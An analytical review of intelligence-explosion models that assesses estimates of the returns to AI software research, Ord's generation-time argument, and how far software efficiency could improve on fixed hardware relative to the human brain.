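In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), Ord examines how general these results are. He starts with the usual equation, in which the rate of improvement is proportional to some power of the current level. He calls that power r, but it differs from Forethought's r, which is p/β. Ord's r is 1 + λ − β in the model without experiments, and 1 + p − β when Forethought's α is included. Forethought's median values give an r of 1.05 by Ord's definition and 1.2 by Forethought's. The two are always on the same side of 1, so Ord agrees with Forethought about when progress accelerates in this model.

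Ord argues that progress can keep accelerating without reaching infinity at a finite date. Accelerating progress does reach infinity if it follows a power law, but not if the rate of improvement is proportional to A × log(A), where A is the level of the technology. The second case could arise if each AI researcher's contribution rose slightly with the total number of researchers, perhaps because they learned from one another. Ord admits that this is a narrow special case, and that crowding among researchers or ideas becoming harder to find could easily rule it out.

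Ord's more important argument is that improvements arrive in steps. An AI system has to find an improvement, and someone or something has to build it into a working successor, before the successor can start looking for the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some positive minimum, only finitely many generations can occur before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total improvement by that date is finite, however large the steps become.

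Progress can become infinite in a finite time only if generation times shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. Ord takes an example from Solomonoff's 1985 paper, in which AI systems design the computers they run on. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the second takes one year because the designers now think twice as fast, the third takes half a year, and so on, so speed reaches infinity after four years. If the generation times were instead 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their sum would grow without limit, and speed would stay finite at every date.

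Ord proves that if generation times shrink fast enough, almost any improvement per generation is enough for an intelligence explosion. The improvements can even get smaller, provided their sum grows without limit. But even enormous improvements can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

Forethought's rule uses doubling times. Shrinking doubling times show that progress is accelerating, but the rule doesn't include generation time, which is the time before a better system can take over the research. For example, the doubling time is one month whether a system doubles software every month or quadruples it every two months.

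This matters for the window even though the ceiling already rules out infinite efficiency. Suppose that each generation in the toy explosion doubles efficiency but takes at least half a month. The first five doublings would still take about six months, and after that efficiency would double every half month. By the end of the eighth month, when the original formula reaches infinity, efficiency would have doubled almost nine times. Ord finds a path of this kind quite plausible, in which growth accelerates as machines replace people, continues at a high but constant exponential rate, and then levels off as software approaches its limits.

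He also doubts that measuring returns over a limited period can reveal much. Whether growth continues to infinity depends on returns at every later level, and strong returns at some levels can make up for weak returns at others. He still treats a measured value above his threshold as some evidence for an explosion, but warns that long-run behaviour is extremely sensitive to small differences near the threshold and that measurements of AI progress are rough and noisy.

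The value of r matters more the more progress one waits for. If the speed-up is Forethought's median of 8, p stays at 0.3, and the ceiling is ignored, three years' worth of AI progress would take about seven months with an r of 1.1 and twelve months with an r of 0.9. Ten years' worth would take about 16 months with an r of 1.1 and seven years with an r of 0.9.

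## What the evidence says about the returns to software research

No one can measure r precisely enough to tell 0.9 from 1.1, but past human research gives a rough idea of its value.

### How researchers measure r

The usual way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose the computing power needed to train an image classifier to a given accuracy halves every nine months, while the number of researchers doubles every twelve and a half months. Efficiency then doubles about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers, so r is about 1.4.

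Researchers can measure efficiency by comparing how much computing power old and new programs need for the same result. They usually measure effort by counting people or published papers. Strictly, r refers to all the research ever done in a field, not just this year's. If effort grows at a steady rate, the running total grows at the same rate and the distinction doesn't matter. But if a field suddenly starts hiring faster, as AI companies did after ChatGPT came out, the total at first grows more slowly than the headcount, so an estimate of r based on headcount will be too low.

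The method also assumes that every doubling of effort produces the same number of doublings in software. Eth and Davidson defend this partly by pointing to experience curves. The costs of transistors and solar panels, for example, have fallen for decades by a steady percentage with each doubling of the total number produced. But these curves describe production rather than research, and Eth and Davidson admit that most of their support for the formula is speculative or indirect. They consider the formula one of the more plausible sources of an error that would overturn their analysis.

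### Estimates from other kinds of software

Researchers at Epoch AI have estimated r for five areas, which Eth and Davidson collect:

| Area | Central estimate of r | What improved |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | Computing power needed to train an image classifier |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Data needed to train a system by trial and error |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Efficiency of chess programs |
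| Boolean satisfiability | 3.5 | Programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Programs that find the best plan under linear constraints |

Computer vision is the closest to frontier AI, because it also involves training large neural networks. The estimate has a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4, so even for this one field the data don't establish whether the value is above or below 1. The estimate also concerns the compute needed to train a model, while the size of an AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run one.

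The reinforcement learning figure measures savings in data, which help a company less if it is short of chips. Chess programs, satisfiability solvers and linear programming have mostly improved through better hand-designed methods, so they are weak evidence about neural networks, but they show how much returns vary between kinds of software. Chess also has unusually good data, because ratings track the strength of programs year by year, and its central estimate is below 1.

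Eth and Davidson also roughly estimate r for algorithms in general. The median family of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. But nearly half of the families hardly improved, so a slightly different sample could have had a median near zero. They advise being particularly cautious about this figure.

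*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists newer estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published for Epoch AI in 2025: 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, and 1.26 for computer vision, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09. The whole range for language models is above 1, which looks like good evidence for an explosion.

But these figures use Epoch AI's definition of r, which leaves out α. Including α at 0.5 halves them, to about 0.95 and 0.63. The figures also count only gains in training efficiency. Forethought treats each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software, which would return the figures to their original values. Whether language models are above the threshold therefore depends mostly on these two corrections, and both are much less certain than the original measurements.

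Eth and Davidson's best guess for r is between 1 and 4, after allowing for better capabilities and improvements made after a model's initial training. They reduce this to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware would stay constant. If r is equally likely to be anywhere in that range on a log scale, the chance that it exceeds 1 is 50%. This fits their view that an explosion is at least decently likely but that nobody can be confident either way.

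### From 1.4 to 1.2

Forethought starts from the 1.4 for computer vision and makes five adjustments, two upwards and three downwards, which bring it to 1.2.

The first adjustment, for capabilities, uses the exchange rate between training efficiency and software. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is as useful as about 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, while studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Forethought gives more weight to the experiments and uses 2, which raises r from 1.4 to 2.8. This is the largest of the five adjustments, but neither kind of evidence comes from AI systems doing frontier research.

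Forethought then raises r to 4 to account for work done after initial training, such as fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting. There is good evidence that this work helps a lot. According to an analysis that Eth and Davidson cite, a single technique often improves a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, at least in some domains. Whether this work raises r is less clear, because r depends on how much effort the gains took. Many people have started working on these techniques since 2022, and a count of computer vision researchers doesn't include them. Forethought also notes that the techniques may have steeply diminishing returns when the underlying model stays the same.

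Forethought's first downward adjustment reduces r from 4 to 3, because the supply of compute for experiments is fixed after ASARA. In the past that supply grew every year, which contributed to the progress that the 1.4 measures. Forethought keeps the reduction small because it thinks the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so companies can't do more experiments of that size than before.

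This reduction looks small under Forethought's own formula, which gives labour and compute equal weight. If researchers and compute for experiments grew equally fast, each was responsible for half of past progress, and r should fall from 4 to 2. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that both have roughly tripled each year at leading companies. A reduction to 3 is right only if the compute that mattered for experiments grew about a third as fast as the number of researchers. That could be true if the largest experiments matter most, but no one has measured it.

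The next adjustment is for hardware scale. Each time researchers got much larger computers, they could look for algorithms that only work at that scale, and the first ones were presumably easy to find. Fixed hardware removes this source of progress. Forethought estimates the effect by comparing two measurements of progress on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. OpenAI kept the level of performance fixed, which should exclude most of the gains from larger hardware, and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI found a doubling time of nine months. Forethought therefore multiplies r by 9/16, which reduces it from 3 to 1.7.

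The difference between the two measurements may not be due to scale. Epoch AI's 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months includes OpenAI's figure, and the two studies cover different years. But more recent evidence suggests that the effect of scale is real and possibly much larger than this difference implies. Tadepalli describes work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older language models with and without individual innovations. They accounted for an efficiency gain of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more at larger scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and changes that didn't depend on scale contributed a factor of only 2.6.

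Software could still improve appreciably on fixed chips, because a company would keep its present, enormous scale and could look for algorithms that suit it. But much of the past gain came from applying better algorithms to ever more compute. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. Beyond that point, improving the algorithms further achieves nothing until the company gets more chips.

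Finally, Forethought expects returns to fall before ASARA arrives, as software research becomes more like other fields, where progress usually takes more effort. It assumes that software is ten OOMs from its limits and that r falls by the same amount with each OOM, which comes to 0.17. Software would gain three OOMs by 2030, reducing r from 1.7 to 1.2. (At the rate Forethought cites, one OOM every two years, software would gain between two and three OOMs by then, so the reduction is slightly generous.)

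This last step depends on how much software improves before ASARA, not on the year ASARA arrives. Anthropic's measured acceleration suggests that today's partial automation has already produced about seven extra doublings of software. If so, those doublings amount to roughly one more OOM of training efficiency, and r would start at about 1.0 instead of 1.2. If software improves less before ASARA than Forethought expects, r would start higher.

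### What the 60% depends on

Forethought doesn't use 1.2 as a fixed value. It draws r from a log-uniform distribution between 0.4 and 3.6, which are a third of 1.2 and three times 1.2. The share of this distribution above 1 is:

log(3.6 ÷ 1) ÷ log(3.6 ÷ 0.4) = 1.28 ÷ 2.20 = 58%

This is where Forethought's "about 60%" chance that progress will accelerate comes from. Forethought also gives a probability of about 60% to its main result, that more than three years of AI progress will fit into less than one year, but the match is a coincidence. In some simulation runs, r is below 1 but three years of progress still fit into one because the initial speed-up is large. In others, r is above 1 but the initial speed-up is too small for that to happen.

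The width of the distribution has little effect on the chance, which would be 63% if the ends were half and twice the median, and 56% if they were a fifth and five times the median. The median matters much more. The table shows the effect of changing one adjustment at a time, with the ends still at a third and three times the median.

| Change to Forethought's adjustments | Median r | Chance that r is above 1 |
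|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 58% |
| Capabilities: multiply by 1.7 instead of 2 | 1.0 | 51% |
| Capabilities: multiply by 2.5 instead of 2 | 1.5 | 68% |
| Capabilities: no adjustment | 0.6 | 27% |
| Work after initial training: no adjustment | 0.8 | 41% |
| Compute for experiments: halve r | 0.8 | 40% |
| Scale of hardware: no adjustment | 2.1 | 84% |
| Falling returns before ASARA: no adjustment | 1.7 | 74% |

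None of these changes makes an explosion nearly certain or rules it out, but most are about as defensible as the values they replace. Together, the upward adjustments almost triple r and the downward ones divide it by more than three. The final 1.2 is close to the original 1.4 only because the two sets of adjustments nearly cancel out, so the five corrections don't make the 58% a reliable measurement.

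Forethought considers the adjustment for capabilities speculative, so it also estimates r without it, counting only improvements that let a company run more copies of the same AI on the same chips. A fourfold gain in training efficiency reduces the compute needed to run a model by a factor of two to four, so Forethought lowers the 1.4 to about 1. It then adds other ways to reduce the compute needed to run models, such as storing their numbers with less precision, removing unneeded parameters or giving easy tasks to smaller models. This raises r to between 1 and 2, and Forethought concludes that r is fairly likely to exceed 1 even if capabilities don't improve.

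The check leaves out all the downward adjustments for fixed hardware and falling returns, so it is less reassuring than it seems. Reducing the range of 1 to 2 by the same proportions as before for compute and hardware scale gives about 0.4 to 0.8, before returns fall any further. Those reductions may be too large here, since making a model run on less compute doesn't usually require huge experiments. Still, on Forethought's numbers, r is above 1 mainly because smarter AI researchers contribute more than additional ones.

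That belief is reasonable, since a thousand mediocre researchers can't necessarily replace one excellent one, and companies pay excellent researchers more. But the case for an explosion then depends mainly on how much intelligence helps research, for which there is very little data, rather than on the much better documented fall in the compute needed to get a given result.

### Poor data and the case for experiments

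Ho and Whitfill concluded in 2025 that the debate needs experiments. The data researchers have used so far were not collected for this purpose and are poorly suited to it.

Counting papers is a poor way to measure research effort. A count of papers on language leaves out work that companies keep secret and ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" from computer vision that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, relies on. Counting the staff and chips of AI companies instead leaves out universities, whose research the companies also use. Universities have grown more slowly, so leaving them out exaggerates the growth of effort and makes the estimate of r too low.

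Measurements of software progress are no better as evidence. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates for language models ranging from a 1.5-fold gain a year, for initial training at small scale, to a tenfold gain when everything that goes into a model is counted. If research effort triples each year, the lowest estimate gives a return of about 0.4 and the highest gives 2.1. The threefold gain they use in their own calculation gives a return of 1. Most of the estimates are also averages over many years, so they can't show whether returns have recently been rising or falling.

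An experiment could separate the effects of labour and compute, which have always changed together. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give different teams randomly chosen amounts of each and measure how much progress each team makes. Because this would be expensive, they also propose using AI labour in place of extra people. A company could also ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still.

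Experiments have limits too. Testing whether an improvement found in small models still works in the largest ones requires training one of the largest, which few organisations can afford. No company can yet test what 900 times its present research labour would do on the same chips. The formula behind r comes from studies of whole economies, where research effort grows by a few per cent a year, and nobody knows if it still works when effort increases almost a thousandfold at once. Small experiments could still improve on Forethought's adjustments, several of which are informed guesses about things a company could try.

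### Is today's loop strong enough?

All the estimates so far are meant to predict what happens once AI does all the research. Two papers from autumn 2026 examine the loop as it is now, with people still doing much of the work. Their results are easy to mistake for estimates of the same thing.

Cunningham and colleagues, economists led by a researcher at METR, measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate from the relation between compute and scores that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They assume a return to research of 1, which means that each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last. For progress to accelerate without more people or chips, 4.5 extra points must therefore at least double the productivity of research, a gain of about 15% per point.

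The actual gain seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. Anthropic's staff later said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues doubt this, but even if it is true, a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency would raise research productivity by about half, which is less than the doubling required.

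Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress doesn't yet sustain its own acceleration, but that the feedback is getting stronger. The 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from little help to a lot of help, and recent models may well add more per point than earlier ones. If the 12-fold gain reported in the later staff polls were real, the increase from 4 to 12 would meet the threshold as long as it took no more than about seven points, but those polls are very weak evidence.

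The threshold is also uncertain. If software improves tenfold a year, the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues list, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. The feedback would then already be strong enough, if staff really are four times as productive. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

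Feedback is weak today but could be stronger after ASARA. In this model, the effect of better AI depends on how much of a company's research spending goes to AI labour, and that share has probably been small. With full automation, AI would supply all the labour. Cunningham and colleagues don't do the calculation for this case, but their figures allow a rough one. They estimate that one more point on the index is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more copies of an AI. By that estimate, a doubling of training efficiency would be worth between one and two doublings of the number of copies, so Forethought's exchange rate of 2 is at the top of the range.

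With a return to research of 1 and equal weights for labour and compute, r after full automation would be between 0.5 and 1, so growth would fizzle out or, at best, stay steady. If software really improves tenfold a year, r would be between 1 and 2. This suggests that Forethought's estimate of 1.2 is not particularly cautious, but it hardly refutes it, because the estimate for the value of a point combines two separate studies and relies on work from 2023.

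Cunningham and colleagues also point out that progress may accelerate only for a while. AI may be best at improving algorithms whose results are easy to check, such as the low-level code that runs calculations on chips. If that code already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast. Once AI has made such improvements, the slower parts of research limit progress again. A company could therefore see very high returns for a time, and an estimate of r from that period would be too high.

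### Separating capability from efficiency

Tadepalli argues that a single r hides an important distinction between AI's capability and its efficiency. The standard model treats all research labour as interchangeable, so enough first-year computer science students could replace any brilliant researcher. He instead divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary. AI can improve by becoming able to do more of these tasks, which he calls capability, or by doing more work per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do, which he calls efficiency.

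An explosion requires AI both to become more efficient and to take on new tasks fast enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, the work left to people limits overall progress, and if it only takes on new tasks, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more work. Each kind of improvement therefore has its own r, and progress keeps accelerating only if the lower of the two is above 1.

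Tadepalli estimates the returns to capability using METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He uses the lengths of the tasks in METR's test suite to estimate that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of this progress that came from more compute, he gets a central estimate of 3.45 for the returns, well above the threshold.

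The returns to efficiency are much closer to 1. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth into one of about 2.5-fold a year and compares it with the growth in research staff, which is about 2.4-fold a year. This gives an estimated return of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both kinds of return exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor and come from past AI development.

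Efficiency has the lower returns of the two in 80% of the simulations. Knowing how fast it improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for knowing everything else. Tadepalli combines four estimates of this rate, which range from 9% a year for gains that don't depend on scale to more than threefold a year for the falling price of running models at a fixed level of performance. Used individually, these estimates would put the returns to efficiency anywhere from 0.1 to 1.4.

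Like Cunningham and colleagues, Tadepalli models partial automation. People always keep some of the tasks in his model, and he says it is unsuited to a world in which AI does all of them. If the model is applied to full automation anyway, the condition for capability disappears, because there are no tasks left to take over, and only efficiency matters. The returns to efficiency are above 1 in 56% of his simulations, almost the same as Forethought's 58%.

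The two figures agree mostly by luck, since they leave out different things. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments. If compute had the same weight as labour, his 1.07 would fall to about 0.5. His data also track the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, so they don't capture the benefit of AI researchers becoming better than any human. Forethought tries to include this benefit by doubling r.

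## How far software could improve before it reaches its limits

Whatever r is when ASARA arrives, it must eventually fall to zero, because software can't keep improving on the same chips forever. Forethought gives the example of a basic calculator, which no program could make as capable as a top human expert. Eth and Davidson argue more generally that a fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, so there is a limit to how good the best one can be. This argument doesn't establish how far away that limit is.

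Forethought estimates that software will have 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of room for improvement when a company trains ASARA, AI that can fully automate AI research. In its simulation, Forethought treats every value in that range as equally likely, so the median is 11. Because it counts one order of magnitude as a year of AI progress, the range is equivalent to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

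These OOMs measure how much more a company could get out of the same training compute. After a gain of 11 OOMs, it could use its existing chips to train AI systems that would have needed 100 billion times as much compute with the software it had when ASARA arrived. Nobody could ever carry out the larger training run for comparison, so the figure extrapolates today's relation between compute and ability a very long way.

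Forethought thinks there may be much less room to reduce the compute needed to train ASARA itself, and doesn't claim that a company could do it with a hundred-billionth of the compute. A reduction of 16 orders of magnitude would mean training an expert AI researcher with 10¹² operations, which a modern phone can do in about a second.

### From ASARA to the human brain

Forethought starts by estimating the computation a person needs to become an expert. It assumes that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ over 30 years. It also assumes that training ASARA takes 10²⁸ operations, a tenth of what Epoch AI thinks the largest company could manage by the end of the decade. ASARA would then learn 10,000 times less efficiently than a person, so software could improve by four orders of magnitude just by matching human learning.

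This comparison only makes sense if ASARA and a human expert, once trained, do equally useful work per operation. Forethought chose this assumption because it fits the definition of ASARA. A company that trained ASARA in about four months would need chips that together do 10²¹ operations a second. The same chips could run a million copies at the brain's 10¹⁵ operations a second, and those copies would do about 900 times the work of a thousand researchers.

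Forethought widens its estimate of the gap to between two and six OOMs because both the brain's computation and ASARA's training compute are very uncertain. The gap also depends on how ASARA comes about. If better algorithms let a company train ASARA with 10²⁷ operations instead of 10²⁸, software will have made one OOM of the possible gains, leaving only three before it matches human learning.

Two papers from March 2025 start from 10²⁹ operations and so get a gap of five OOMs. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gets 10²⁹ by assuming that training compute will grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses the same starting point. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also gives a gap of very roughly five OOMs, but for today's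 language models, which can't yet do everything a human expert can, so the comparison is less direct.

This is the better-supported part of the estimate, because the brain shows that learning this efficient is physically possible. It may not be possible on a company's existing chips, though. Forethought notes that evolution developed the brain's hardware and software together, which isn't possible when only the software can change. Forethought raises this only when discussing gains beyond the brain, but the same problem could keep software from fully matching the brain's efficiency.

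### Improving on the brain

Forethought then lists seven ways AI could learn more efficiently than people do. The last column of the table gives a judgement of what kind of evidence supports each range.

| Source of gain | Forethought's range | In OOMs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data | 10 to 100,000 times | 1 to 5 | Analogy with language models |
| More relevant data | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 | Rough measurement of study time |
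| Better data | 3 to 300 times | 0.5 to 2.5 | Guess |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | 0.5 to 2 | Guess |
| Variation between people | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 | Analogy with differences in IQ |
| Better learning rules | 3 to 30 times | 0.5 to 1.5 | Guess |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 | Guess |
| Total | | 4 to 14 | |

The estimate for more relevant data is the closest to a measurement. Someone training to be an AI researcher spends at most eight hours a day learning relevant things, and an AI system could spend 24, which gives a factor of three. This assumes that the rest of a person's experience contributes nothing to research, but people learn to talk, plan and judge evidence largely outside their formal studies.

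Forethought expects better data to help because people learn much faster from an outstanding teacher, and because AI could eventually supply examples of work better than any human's. Some evidence suggests that such gains can be large. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute, or about 33 times less. However, the most capable AI in the world has no better model to imitate, so this example mostly shows how to reach a known ability with less compute.

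The brain has physical constraints that computers avoid. Its signals travel slowly, it can't use the same connection strengths in several places at once, and each connection adjusts itself using only nearby activity. Computers have other constraints, such as the time it takes to move data in and out of memory. No one has measured how much the brain's constraints reduce its learning efficiency.

To account for variation between people, Forethought supposes that combining the best mutations could raise human IQ by more than 100 points. It roughly estimates that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning would raise IQ by 30 points, so a 100-point gain would be equivalent to about ten times as much computation. This extends the IQ scale far beyond anyone it could be tested on.

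The argument for better learning rules is that evolution searches blindly and the human genome holds at most about a billion bits, whereas AI could write much more complicated algorithms. Davidson, who worked on the August estimate, later said this item basically stands for all other possible improvements and has particularly little evidence behind it. Coordination could improve because copies of an AI could exchange internal states directly instead of using language. But this improves teamwork, and Forethought's λ already includes some of the problems with teamwork.

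Forethought lowers its total from 4–14 orders of magnitude (OOMs) to 4–10, because 14 seems extremely high and some gains may be counted more than once. For example, the relevance and quality of data clearly overlap. But if gains are double-counted, the minimum of 4 should also fall, and Forethought leaves it unchanged.

The first published version gave the total as 4 to 12 orders of magnitude. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the items add up to 14, and Davidson corrected the sum but kept the limit of 10. The gap between the total's upper end and the limit therefore grew from two orders of magnitude to four without any new evidence. This suggests that the 10 is mostly a judgement about what sounds plausible.

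Adding up the minimums and the maximums also exaggerates the uncertainty if the items are independent. Drawing each item separately and uniformly in OOMs from its range gives an average total of 9 OOMs, with 90% of totals between about 7 and 11. About a quarter of the totals exceed Forethought's limit of 10. But the items probably aren't independent, since the same people guessed most of them and may have been too cautious or too generous throughout.

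### Is the brain undertrained?

The estimate for more data matters most because it contributes up to five of the 14 OOMs. It relies on DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper, which found that a language model makes the best use of its training compute when trained on about 20 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter (an adjustable number in the network).

Forethought treats the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses as parameters and assumes it takes in one data point a second, or 10⁹ over 30 years. By the Chinchilla rule, a network of that size should be trained on 2 × 10¹⁵ data points, which would take more than 60 million years at this rate. A much smaller network trained on more data should therefore perform equally well with far less computation. Forethought estimated from a graph that this would save more than five orders of magnitude of computation, and a proper calculation by the researcher Tamay Besiroglu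 gave 4.5.

Taken literally, this result is hard to believe. A reduction of 4.5 OOMs would leave about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so this would be enough to train a network with about 500 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. Such a network would be smaller than GPT-2. Developers have trained many models of this size, and none has come anywhere near human ability.

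The Chinchilla rule in this form therefore can't apply to the brain. A second of human experience may contain far more information than a token of text, or the brain may learn more from each piece of information than language models do. Either way, the brain has less to gain from extra data than the calculation suggests. Forethought acknowledges that the brain's best ratio of data to size might be completely different.

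It is still plausible that the brain could benefit from more data. Animals don't live for thousands of years, so there was little selection for brains that make the best use of that much experience. But this argument doesn't support any particular number. If more data were worth only one OOM, the seven items would add up to between 4 and 10, which is the range Forethought uses. So the limit of 10 is more reasonable than the reasons Forethought gives for it.

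### What past progress suggests

Forethought mentions one historical reason to doubt its median estimate of how far software could improve after ASARA. The largest gain it found in Epoch AI's data was about two OOMs over three years, for reaching GPT-2's performance, and its estimate is more than five times as many OOMs.

Finnveden objected that this record measures the wrong kind of progress. Epoch AI measured how much less compute researchers needed to reach a fixed level of ability, whereas Forethought's limits concern how much more ability they could get from a fixed amount of compute. There may be much more room for the second kind of improvement. Davidson agreed that this weakened the historical argument, and he knew of no data on the second kind. He suggested that researchers could gather data by training the best model they can today with only the compute used for GPT-2 or GPT-3,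 then estimating how much compute the old methods would have needed to match it.

More recent estimates of software progress are larger but even less certain. Epoch AI guesses that software has been improving tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. At tenfold a year, software would have improved by six OOMs in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024. If so, another 11 OOMs would seem much less strange. But Epoch AI finds a million-fold gain hard to explain, because the two models' algorithms aren't very different. It suspects that much of the gain came from better data and from algorithms that help more at larger scale.

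The benefit of a better algorithm can grow with the amount of compute used. In one test, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, when both used 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The room for software improvement therefore depends partly on the hardware, and past gains made while compute was growing overstate what software could achieve without more compute.

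If software progress is faster, each OOM also represents fewer years of progress. Davidson and colleagues put growth in training compute at 4.2-fold a year. If software improves tenfold a year, effective compute has been growing about 42-fold, or 1.6 OOMs, a year. A limit 11 OOMs away would then be about seven years' worth of progress instead of eleven.

### When acceleration ends

In Forethought's simulation, r falls steadily to zero at the limit, and progress stops accelerating when r reaches 1. The share of the distance over which progress accelerates is therefore:

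share = 1 − 1 ÷ starting value of r

This comes to 17% if r starts at Forethought's median of 1.2, and 58% if it starts at 2.4. The table shows how many OOMs software gains before acceleration ends.

| Starting r | Limit 6 OOMs away | Limit 11 OOMs away | Limit 16 OOMs away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| 2.4 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| 3.6 | 4.3 | 7.9 | 11.6 |

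A more distant limit makes the greatest difference when r is high, because progress then has longer to build on earlier acceleration. With p at 0.3 and r starting at 1.2, the pace peaks at about 1.2 times its initial level if the limit is 6 OOMs away and 1.5 times if it is 16 OOMs away. If r starts at 2.4, the same change in the limit raises the peak from about nine times the initial pace to more than 300 times. The fastest scenarios therefore require both high returns and a distant limit, and they assume that nothing else holds research back.

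After the peak, progress slows long before software reaches the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 0.12 by the time software has covered nine tenths of the distance to the limit. Each doubling then takes 4.6 times as long as the one before. The final gains would come so slowly that the exact position of the limit would hardly matter by then.

Forethought's median values aren't quite consistent about how far today's software is from its limits. Forethought assumes about 10 OOMs when it lowers r from 1.7 to 1.2 for progress before ASARA, but uses a median of 14 when it simulates a gradual rise to ASARA. The distance should be 14 if software gains three OOMs before ASARA and is then 11 OOMs from its limits. Using 14 in both places would make r about 1.3 when ASARA arrives, and acceleration would last for 2.8 OOMs instead of 1.8.

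These figures all depend on r falling steadily. If the limit were 11 OOMs away and r instead stayed at 1.2 until software was within one OOM of it, acceleration would last for ten OOMs.

Ord describes a more familiar way for growth to approach a ceiling, the S-shaped logistic curve, in which a term that limits growth starts out tiny and only later becomes important. If software followed this curve, it would still be growing at 90% of its original rate when it was one OOM below the ceiling. Ord expects that models of explosive growth could similarly fit well until software came close to some upper bound. He doesn't claim that AI software will follow the logistic curve, but the example shows that a ceiling need not slow progress as early as Forethought assumes.

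### Is the range too wide or too narrow?

Several readers of the August report thought its range was far too narrow for such weak evidence. One asked why better learning rules should bring a gain of 3 to 30 times, rather than 300 or 3 million. Known physical limits hardly help to answer this. For chips, Forethought can use Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, which leaves room for energy efficiency to improve by about 6.5 orders of magnitude with ordinary computing. No comparable law limits how much a system can learn from a given amount of computation.

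Davidson accepted that the true uncertainty is much greater than the simulation's range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. He had asked people with relevant expertise how AI could improve on the brain and how large they guessed the gains would be, then had others review the answers. He thought another week of research and interviews could improve the estimate substantially.

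He still maintained that the list provides some evidence, because the interviews could have turned up no large improvements beyond the brain but turned up several. That is a fair defence of the view that considerable room remains, but it doesn't help much in estimating the upper limit, because a list of improvements people can already imagine can't rule out others.

Finnveden also questioned whether 14 OOMs is so extreme, since the limit concerns what arbitrarily advanced technology could achieve. He noted that the cost of transistors fell by about eight OOMs between 1969 and 2005, though he acknowledged that the example was somewhat cherry-picked. Davidson replied that transistors began far behind anything evolution had produced. He also drew a comparison with energy efficiency, where the brain is about six OOMs less efficient than Landauer's limit allows. That is close to the middle of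 his range of 4 to 10 OOMs for learning efficiency, but the two kinds of efficiency needn't have similar limits.

To test how much Finnveden's objection matters, Davidson reran the simulation with the maximum gain beyond the brain raised from 10 to 16 OOMs. The chance of fitting ten years of progress into one year rose from around 15% to around 25%. The chance of fitting in three years of progress hardly changed, which makes sense because three years require only three OOMs, and software could gain that much even if the limit were as close as Forethought thinks possible.

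The papers from March 2025 base their figures for gains beyond the brain on the same estimate of 4 to 10 OOMs, so they don't settle the question. Adding five OOMs for the gap between AI and human learning gives 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. Davidson and colleagues use about 12 in their analysis and about 13 in their summary. They compare this improvement to four more jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, assuming each further OOM of effective compute helps as much as recent ones have.

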